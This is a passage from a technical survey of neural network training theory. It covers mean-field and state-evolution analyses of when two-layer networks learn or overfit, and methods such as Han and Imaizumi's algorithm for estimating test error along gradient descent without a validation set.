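Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the equations by alternating between sampling neurons from the current kernels and averaging over those neurons to update the kernels. This takes polynomial time, whereas computing the exact tensor-program limit can take exponential time. But each kernel has an entry for every pair of sample-time combinations, so 1,000 data samples and 100 time steps give $10^{10}$ entries before using symmetry. State evolution for random data averages over the data samples, so the size of its equations does not depend on $n$.

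### When large networks learn and when they overfit

Montanari and Urbani combine the two approaches. They first let $n$ and $d$ go to infinity at fixed width $q$, and then let $q$ grow with $\alpha=n/(qd)$ fixed. The data follow a single-index model with Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance $\tau^2$. Gradient flow trains both layers of a network whose output is an average over its $q$ neurons, keeping the length of each first-layer weight vector fixed. Montanari and Urbani speed up the flow by a factor of $n/d$, which offsets the factor $1/q$ in the gradients, so neurons can move by order one in unit time.

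Two simplifications make the large-width analysis possible. First, all output weights start at the same value and the first-layer weights start in random directions. This makes the neurons interchangeable, so the $q\times q$ covariance matrices have only two distinct entries, one for a neuron with itself and one for a pair of different neurons. Second, the analysis replaces the error on each sample, viewed as a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian process that has the same mean and covariance. This replacement is an approximation, so the resulting DMFT equations are not exact for the original network.

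**Learning takes a time of order 1.** Suppose that the output weights start at a size that does not depend on $q$. Let $a$ be the common output weight and $v$ the normalized overlap of a neuron with the hidden direction. For standard normal variables $G$ and $G'$ with correlation $c$, define $h(c)=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)\sigma(G')]$ and $\hat\varphi(c)=\mathbb E[\varphi(G)\sigma(G')]$. At large width,

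$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{dv}{dt}&=\alpha a(1-v^2)\big[\hat\varphi'(v)-a\,h'(v^2)\,v\big],\\
\frac{da}{dt}&=\alpha\big[\hat\varphi(v)-a\,h(v^2)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

These are mean-field equations without memory. The training and test errors are both $\tau^2+\mathbb E[\varphi(G)^2]-2a\hat\varphi(v)+a^2h(v^2)$. If the link equals the activation and has a linear component, $a$ and $v$ approach 1 and both errors fall to $\tau^2$, the lowest possible test error.

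**Overfitting takes a time of order $q$.** A 1996 theorem of Bartlett implies that to memorize noise, the network needs output weights whose average absolute value is at least a constant times $\tau\sqrt{\alpha q}$. If the constant were 1, then with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\tau=1$ this bound would be 5.5 for 100 neurons and 55 for 10,000. According to DMFT, the output weights slowly grow to order $\sqrt q$. The first-layer weights adjust quickly, so at each moment the errors are close to what they would be if the output weights were fixed at their current size.

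The training error then goes to zero, while the test error rises and the overlap $v$ falls to about $1/\sqrt q$. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". In their example with $\tau=0.3$ and $h(c)=\hat\varphi(c)=0.9c+c^3/6$, the test error first falls to 0.09, but their formula gives at least 0.26 at the end of training, so stopping early gives a much lower test error than training until the network fits every label.

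| Claim | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and the test error follow the mean-field equations | Up to $(c\log q)^{1/3}$ | Proved for bounded, smooth activations and bounded, Lipschitz links |
| The gap between test and training error is small | Much less than $q^{1/4}$ | Proved for bounded, Lipschitz activations and Lipschitz links |
| The gap is small | Much less than $q$ | Heuristic, from DMFT |
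| The network overfits and loses the hidden direction | Order $q$ | Heuristic, from DMFT and its numerical solutions; simulations agree |

At $q=10^4$, ignoring constants, the times in the first three rows are 2.1, 10 and 10,000. The proof behind the second row shows that the output weights grow at most linearly in time, which limits how much noise the network can fit, but it does not show when overfitting starts. To estimate that time, Montanari and Urbani calculate the first correction to the mean-field equations, find that it grows like $t/q$, and assume that this growth continues beyond times of order 1. Their numerical solutions support a time of order $q$ but cannot determine the precise scaling.

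The simulations used stochastic gradient descent on actual networks. With pure-noise labels, the results agreed well with DMFT despite the Gaussian approximation. The output weights divided by $\sqrt q$ followed nearly the same curve across widths when plotted against $t/q$.

Starting with output weights of order $\sqrt q$ removes most of the separation. The network first learns the best linear approximation to the target, in a time of order $1/q$. Over times of order 1, the first-layer weights move only at right angles to the hidden direction, so the training error falls while the test error stays constant. In the same example, the test error is again at least 0.26 because little feature learning occurs.

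Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks start to overfit later. This holds at fixed $\alpha$, where doubling the width also doubles the number of samples, so it does not mean that adding neurons delays overfitting on a given dataset. The analysis covers only targets that the network can start learning immediately. Some targets with several hidden directions need a search of about $\log d$ steps, which would require another order of limits.

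### One-pass training connects the two limits

With fresh data at every step there is no memory, and width and dimension can grow together. Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, studied a network that averages over $q$ neurons and learns from a smaller network of the same type. Each step uses one new sample, and only the first layer changes. Let $\gamma$ be the learning rate without the extra factor $d$ used earlier. The outcome depends on $\gamma/q$:

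- If $\gamma/q$ goes to zero as a power of $d$, batch noise disappears in the limit and the network can learn the target perfectly. The number of samples needed is of order $qd/\gamma$.
- If $\gamma/q$ stays constant, the error levels off at a value that depends on the label noise and the learning rate.
- If $\gamma/q$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, noise dominates and the overlaps with the target stay at their initial values.
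- If $\gamma/q$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$, the theorem no longer guarantees a deterministic limit.

Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, give the condition for a deterministic description as $\gamma/(qd)\to0$. Their theorem also assumes that $\gamma/q$ stays bounded. The error in the overlaps is then at most

$$
e^{Ct}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{qd}},
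$$

where each sample advances the time $t$ by $\gamma/(qd)$. With $\gamma=1$, $q=10$ and $d=1000$, the square root is 0.01 and one unit of time takes 10,000 samples. The condition can hold because $d$ is large, because $q$ is large or because $\gamma$ is small, so one set of equations covers all three cases.

These equations contain the overlaps between all pairs of neurons, so they become intractable for wide networks. If the initial weights are drawn independently from a rotationally invariant distribution, one can track only each neuron's overlaps with the $k$ target directions and the length of its remaining part. For $q=1000$ and $k=5$, this reduces the number of variables from about a million to 6,000. When $\gamma/q$ is small, the additional error in the predicted test error is at most of order $1/\sqrt q+1/\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that grows exponentially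 in time. Over a fixed time, $q$ and $d$ can therefore go to infinity in either order. The bound does not cover a search whose length grows with $\log d$.

### Is fixed width closer to practice?

Han and Imaizumi argue that it is, because widely used networks have modest widths compared with their numbers of samples and input features. They give four examples, all from 2020 or earlier:

| Model | Depth $L$ | Width $q$ | Samples $n$ | Features $d$ |
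|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 1.3 million | About 150,000 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | About 66 | About 640 | 1.3 million | About 1 million |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 | 1,024 | 1.3 million | About 200,000 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | About 12,000 | About 300 billion tokens | Up to 25 million |

The fixed-width theorem may not be accurate for these widths, even though they are far below $d$, because the unspecified exponent $c$ in its error bound depends on $q$ and $L$. If $c$ were as large as the width, the factor $d^{-1/c}$ would be 0.98 for EfficientNet-B7, so a million features would reduce the bound by only 2%. A sharper proof might show that the theorem is accurate for much wider networks.

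The table's feature counts also don't reflect how these networks process their inputs. GPT-3's 25 million features are 2,048 tokens with 12,288 numbers each, and the network applies the same weight matrices to every token. ViT-L/16 cuts an image into patches of 768 numbers and maps each patch to 1,024 neurons, so its width exceeds the input dimension of its first layer. Neither network has the large first-layer matrix that the theorem describes.

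Some experiments favour the infinite-width view. When Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR, with the strength of feature learning held fixed, the loss and kernels evolved almost identically at each width. In Yang and Hu's Word2Vec experiments, the performance of finite networks approached that of the feature-learning limit as width grew. Fixed-width theory has the advantage of an exact formula for the gap between training and test error on random data, but Han and Imaizumi leave open how that gap changes with width and depth.

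## Estimating test error during training

Predicting the test error with state evolution requires knowing the link function, the noise level and the distribution of the hidden direction's coordinates. Someone training a network on a given dataset usually knows none of these. However, the gap between training and test error comes entirely from the memory terms in the preactivations, and their coefficients can be estimated from the training data. Adding the estimated terms back to $XW_1$ gives preactivations that behave like those of new inputs, each still paired with its label. The average squared error on these preactivations estimates the test error without any held-out data.

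### Linear regression

In the noiseless regression example with $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.5$, adding $0.25\,r^0$ to the training residual $r^1$ gave a vector whose mean square was the test error. At later steps, one has to add back a part of every earlier residual. With $S=X^{\mathsf T}X/\delta$ and independent features of equal variance, the corrected residual is

$$
\tilde r^t=r^t+\frac{\eta}{\delta}\sum_{s<t}\hat\rho_{ts}\,r^s,\qquad
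\hat\rho_{ts}=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\big[(I-\eta S)^{t-1-s}\big].
$$

In this case the response $\rho_{ts}$ from the multi-layer recursion is a single number, and $\hat\rho_{ts}$ estimates it. After two steps, the formula gives $r^2+0.25\,r^1+0.125\,r^0$ in the limit. The mean square of this sum equals the test error of 0.227.

The coefficients depend only on $X$ and the step size, so computing them does not require knowing $\theta_*$ or the noise level. If the labels are noisy, the formula stays the same and the estimate includes the noise variance.

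Bellec and Tan (2024) proved a general version for the squared loss in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*. Their coefficients come from a small triangular matrix with entries $\frac1n\operatorname{tr}[\eta S(I-\eta S)^k]$. In the example, the first two entries are 0.25 and 0.0625, and inverting the identity minus this matrix gives the coefficients 0.25 and $0.0625+0.25^2=0.125$ again. This version also works for correlated Gaussian features, even if the correlations are unknown.

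The theorem covers momentum and any penalty whose update map is Lipschitz, such as the $\ell_1$ penalty. After a fixed number of steps, the expected error of the estimate is at most $C\,\mathrm{Var}(y)/\sqrt n$, where $C$ depends on the number of steps, the ratio $d/n$, the Lipschitz constant and the correlations. One can therefore stop early by choosing the step with the smallest estimated test error. With probability approaching one, that step's true test error exceeds that of the best step by little more than order $1/\sqrt n$.

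In one simulation, Bellec and Tan ran gradient descent on 1,200 samples with 1,500 correlated features. The variance of the signal was five times that of the noise. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the true and estimated test errors were both lowest at the eighth of 3,000 iterates. The test error rose quickly after that, so it was important to stop at the right time.

*Estimating Generalization Performance Along the Trajectory of Proximal SGD in Robust Regression* (Tan and Bellec, 2024) extends the method to convex losses with bounded slope, such as the Huber loss, and to stochastic gradient descent with batches that contain a fixed fraction of the data. The correction then adds back the earlier loss derivatives instead of the residuals. The extension also allows noise with infinite variance. The squared error on a new label is then infinite too, so the paper instead estimates the error in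 predicting $\langle x,\theta_*\rangle$ plus the average squared noise in the training labels. The second term is the same at every step, so it does not affect the comparison between steps.

### The algorithm for neural networks

For a network of width $q$, the coefficients $\rho_{ts}$ are $q\times q$ matrices that depend on the curvature of the loss. The derivative $D_1$ is the gradient of $\frac12(f_V(r)-y)^2$ in $r$, where $f_V$ is again the function that the deeper layers compute, so its own derivative is

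$$
J(r;y,V)=\nabla f_V(r)\,\nabla f_V(r)^{\mathsf T}+\big(f_V(r)-y\big)\,\nabla^2f_V(r).
$$

The unknown link function affects this matrix only through the label, which is part of the dataset. State evolution also uses the derivative of $D_1$ with respect to the hidden projection, and this derivative depends on the link. But state evolution needs it only to predict how the weights move toward $\theta_*$, and the actual weights are available during training.

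Han and Imaizumi use this in their Algorithm 1, which runs alongside gradient descent. Step $t$ begins with the ordinary gradient computations:

1. The forward pass computes the preactivations $r_i^t$ of every sample and the values in the deeper layers.
2. The backward pass computes the loss derivatives in every layer, including $D_{1,i}^t$.
3. The gradient step updates all the layers and gives $W^{t+1}$.

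The remaining computations are extra:

4. For every sample, differentiate $D_1$ with respect to the $q$ preactivations to get the matrix $J_i^t$.
5. Compute how a change in the sample's left-out preactivation at step $s$ would affect its derivative at step $t$. Starting from $K_i^{tt}=J_i^t$, this is
$$
K_i^{ts}=-\frac{\eta}{\delta}\,J_i^t\sum_{k=s}^{t-1}\hat\rho_{tk}\,K_i^{ks}\qquad(s<t).
$$
6. Average over the samples and update the memory coefficients, with $\hat\rho_{t+1,t}=I$:
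$$
\hat\tau_{ts}=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^nK_i^{ts},\qquad
\hat\rho_{t+1,s}=\hat\rho_{ts}+\sum_{k=s+1}^{t}\hat\tau_{tk}\,\hat\rho_{ks}\quad(s<t).
$$
7. Correct the new preactivations, run the deeper layers on them and average the squared errors:
$$
\hat U^{t+1}=XW_1^{t+1}+\frac{\eta}{\delta}\sum_{s\le t}D_1^s\,\hat\rho_{t+1,s}^{\mathsf T},\qquad
\hat E^{t+1}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_{W^{t+1}}(\hat U_i^{t+1})\big)^2 .
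$$

Here $D_1^s$ has one row per sample, and $f_{W^{t+1}}$ uses the current weights of the deeper layers. Han and Imaizumi write the recursion in step 5 as the inverse of a block-triangular matrix. For linear regression, $J_i^t=1$ for every sample, and the algorithm returns the coefficients 0.25 and 0.125.

Step 5 accounts for most of the extra computation. With the earlier matrices $K_i^{ks}$ stored, it takes about $nt^2q^3/2$ multiplications at gradient step $t$, compared with about $2ndq$ for the first-layer gradient. The ratio is $t^2q^2/(4d)$. With $d=600$ and $q=10$, this ratio reaches about 200 by gradient step 70. With a million features and the same width, it reaches 1 at gradient step 200. The stored matrices contain about $nt^2q^2/2$ numbers. Since $\hat\tau_{ts}$ is an average, a random subset of the samples would probably be enough to estimate it, which would reduce both computation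 and memory.

### The guarantee and the simulations

Let $E_{\rm test}^t$ be the true test error after $t$ steps. Under the five conditions of the main theorem, Han and Imaizumi prove that for any fixed $t$ and any $p\ge1$,

$$
\mathbb E\,\big|\hat E^t-E_{\rm test}^t\big|^p\le(K\Lambda\varkappa)^c\,d^{-1/c}.
$$

The result does not require gradient descent to converge. The proof first shows that the averages of $K_i^{ts}$ over the training samples approach the expectations in state evolution, so the estimated coefficients approach the true ones. The corrected preactivations and the labels then have nearly the same joint distribution as the preactivations and labels of new inputs. As in the main theorem, the exponent $c$ is unspecified.

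The main simulations are the same 70-step runs of two-, three- and five-layer networks in which the shallow layers clearly moved. They used 300 samples, 600 features, a $\tanh$ link, noise with variance $1/4$ and a step size of 2. The estimate closely followed the theoretical test error at every step, both for Gaussian features and for features drawn from a $t$-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the theorem allows. In the two-layer network, the test error began to rise around step 40, and the estimate rose with it.

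These results come from 120 repetitions, while in practice one has a single dataset. The estimates varied much less across repetitions without label noise. Part of the variation with noise is unavoidable, because the average of 300 squared noise values with mean $1/4$ has a standard deviation of 0.02. However, the same noise values enter the estimate at every step, so they shift the whole curve more than they move its minimum.

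The estimate also stayed accurate for two-layer networks when the labels depended on ten hidden projections, $y=\tanh(\|Ux\|)+\varepsilon$ with a $10\times d$ matrix $U$, at 0.5, 1 and 2 samples per feature. Han and Imaizumi expect the theorem to hold for many other kinds of labels, since the algorithm does not use the single-index structure.

The estimate failed for wide networks. In runs with 300 samples and widths of 30, 60 and 150, it moved further from the theoretical test error as the width grew. These runs used only 50 steps and 30 repetitions to limit computation.

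The algorithm also estimated test error poorly for ReLU. Han and Imaizumi set $\sigma''=0$ because ReLU's second derivative is zero away from the kink. Over 50 steps without label noise, the estimates fluctuated strongly and their average drifted away from the test error. This is consistent with the earlier ReLU calculation, in which ignoring the jump in $\sigma'$ gave the wrong average derivative. A correct version would have to estimate how many preactivations lie near zero. The estimates remained accurate for a smoothed ReLU that is quadratic between 0 and 1, although its second derivative still jumps and the theorem requires four bounded derivatives. Han and Imaizumi conjecture that a Lipschitz $\sigma'$ is enough.

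### Non-convex losses and confidence intervals

In *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*, Han and Xu developed the corresponding method for predictors that depend on a single projection. The loss may be non-convex and the features non-Gaussian, but the theorems require more smoothness than those of Bellec and Tan. For instance, they exclude the $\ell_1$ penalty, although the method also worked with it in simulations. The extra computation at step $t$ is of order $nt^2$. The method can estimate test error under a different loss from the one used in training.

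Han and Xu also use the gradients to estimate $\theta_*$ itself. An iterate of gradient descent is a biased estimate because it has moved only part of the way and depends on all the earlier iterates. For linear regression with squared loss, the debiased iterate is

$$
\tilde\theta^t=\theta^t+\frac1\delta X^{\mathsf T}\tilde r^t,
$$

where $\tilde r^t$ is the corrected residual. In the noiseless example after one step, $\frac12X^{\mathsf T}(r^1+0.25\,r^0)$ is approximately $e^1+u^1+0.25\,u^0$. Adding $\theta^1=\theta_*-e^1$ leaves the true coefficients plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.1875.

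This variance is the test error divided by $\delta$, and the same relation holds at every step. A 95% confidence interval for a coefficient is therefore $\tilde\theta_i^t\pm1.96\,(\hat E^t/\delta)^{1/2}$. In the example its half-width is 0.85 after one step and 0.66 after two, for coefficients with mean square 1. The intervals are shortest at the step with the lowest test error. Bellec and Tan derived the same intervals for Gaussian data and showed that they are valid for all but a few coefficients. If the features are correlated, debiasing requires some knowledge of the correlations, but their estimate of the test error does not.

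For other losses and links, the debiased iterate combines all the gradients so far:

$$
\tilde\theta^t=\theta^t+\frac{\eta}{\delta}\sum_{s\le t}\omega_{ts}\,X^{\mathsf T}D^s ,
$$

where $\omega$ is the inverse of the triangular matrix with entries $\hat\tau_{ts}$. A typical coordinate behaves like $b_t\Theta_*$ plus Gaussian noise. One can estimate the noise variance from the loss derivatives, but finding $b_t$ generally requires the length of $\theta_*$ as well. In linear models $b_t=1$. In phase retrieval from a start with no overlap, $b_t$ is zero after any fixed number of steps, so the debiased iterate contains no information about $\theta_*$.

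Han and Xu tested the intervals with 1,200 samples, 1,000 features and 1,000 repetitions of 50 steps each. The link functions included the sigmoid and $z+\sin z$, and the features were Gaussian, $t$-distributed or binary. The 95% intervals contained the true coefficients about 95% of the time, although the simulations used the true length of $\theta_*$ except in linear regression. The intervals were shortest before the test error reached its minimum for the sigmoid link, but after it for logistic regression with logistic loss, so the best time to stop depends on whether the goal is prediction or estimating $\theta_*$.

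### Comparison with a validation set

The usual way to estimate test error is to hold out some samples and measure the error on them. This gives an unbiased estimate for the network trained on the remaining samples, but that network has fewer samples per feature. In the regression example, holding out 20% of the data lowers $\delta$ from 2 to 1.6, which raises the test error after two steps from 0.227 to 0.263. This gap does not shrink as $n$ and $d$ grow together. Tan and Bellec note that five- or ten-fold cross-validation has the same problem, because each fold also trains on a smaller dataset.

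The validation estimate is also noisier because it averages over fewer samples. With noise variance $1/4$, the average squared noise has a standard deviation of 0.046 on a validation set of 60 samples, compared with 0.02 on the full dataset of 300.

Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids most of the bias by training $n$ networks, each with a different sample left out. Han and Xu compared it with their method on 120 samples with 100 features. The two gave similar estimates, but their method was several hundred times faster over 50 steps. Both methods also worked when the labels followed a sigmoid link and the fitted model was linear.

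When there are many samples per feature, holding out data increases the test error only slightly. At $\delta=100$, removing 20% of the samples raises it from 0.2525 to 0.2531 after one step. A validation set also works for ReLU activations, wide networks and long training runs, and it does not require independent features.

The correction can make the estimate worse when its assumptions fail. In the earlier example where $X$ is $\sqrt\delta$ times a random matrix with orthonormal columns, the training error after one step is 0.25, the same as the test error, but the corrected residual is $0.75\,r^0$, which gives an estimate of 0.56. A small validation set is therefore useful for checking the corrected estimate on real data.
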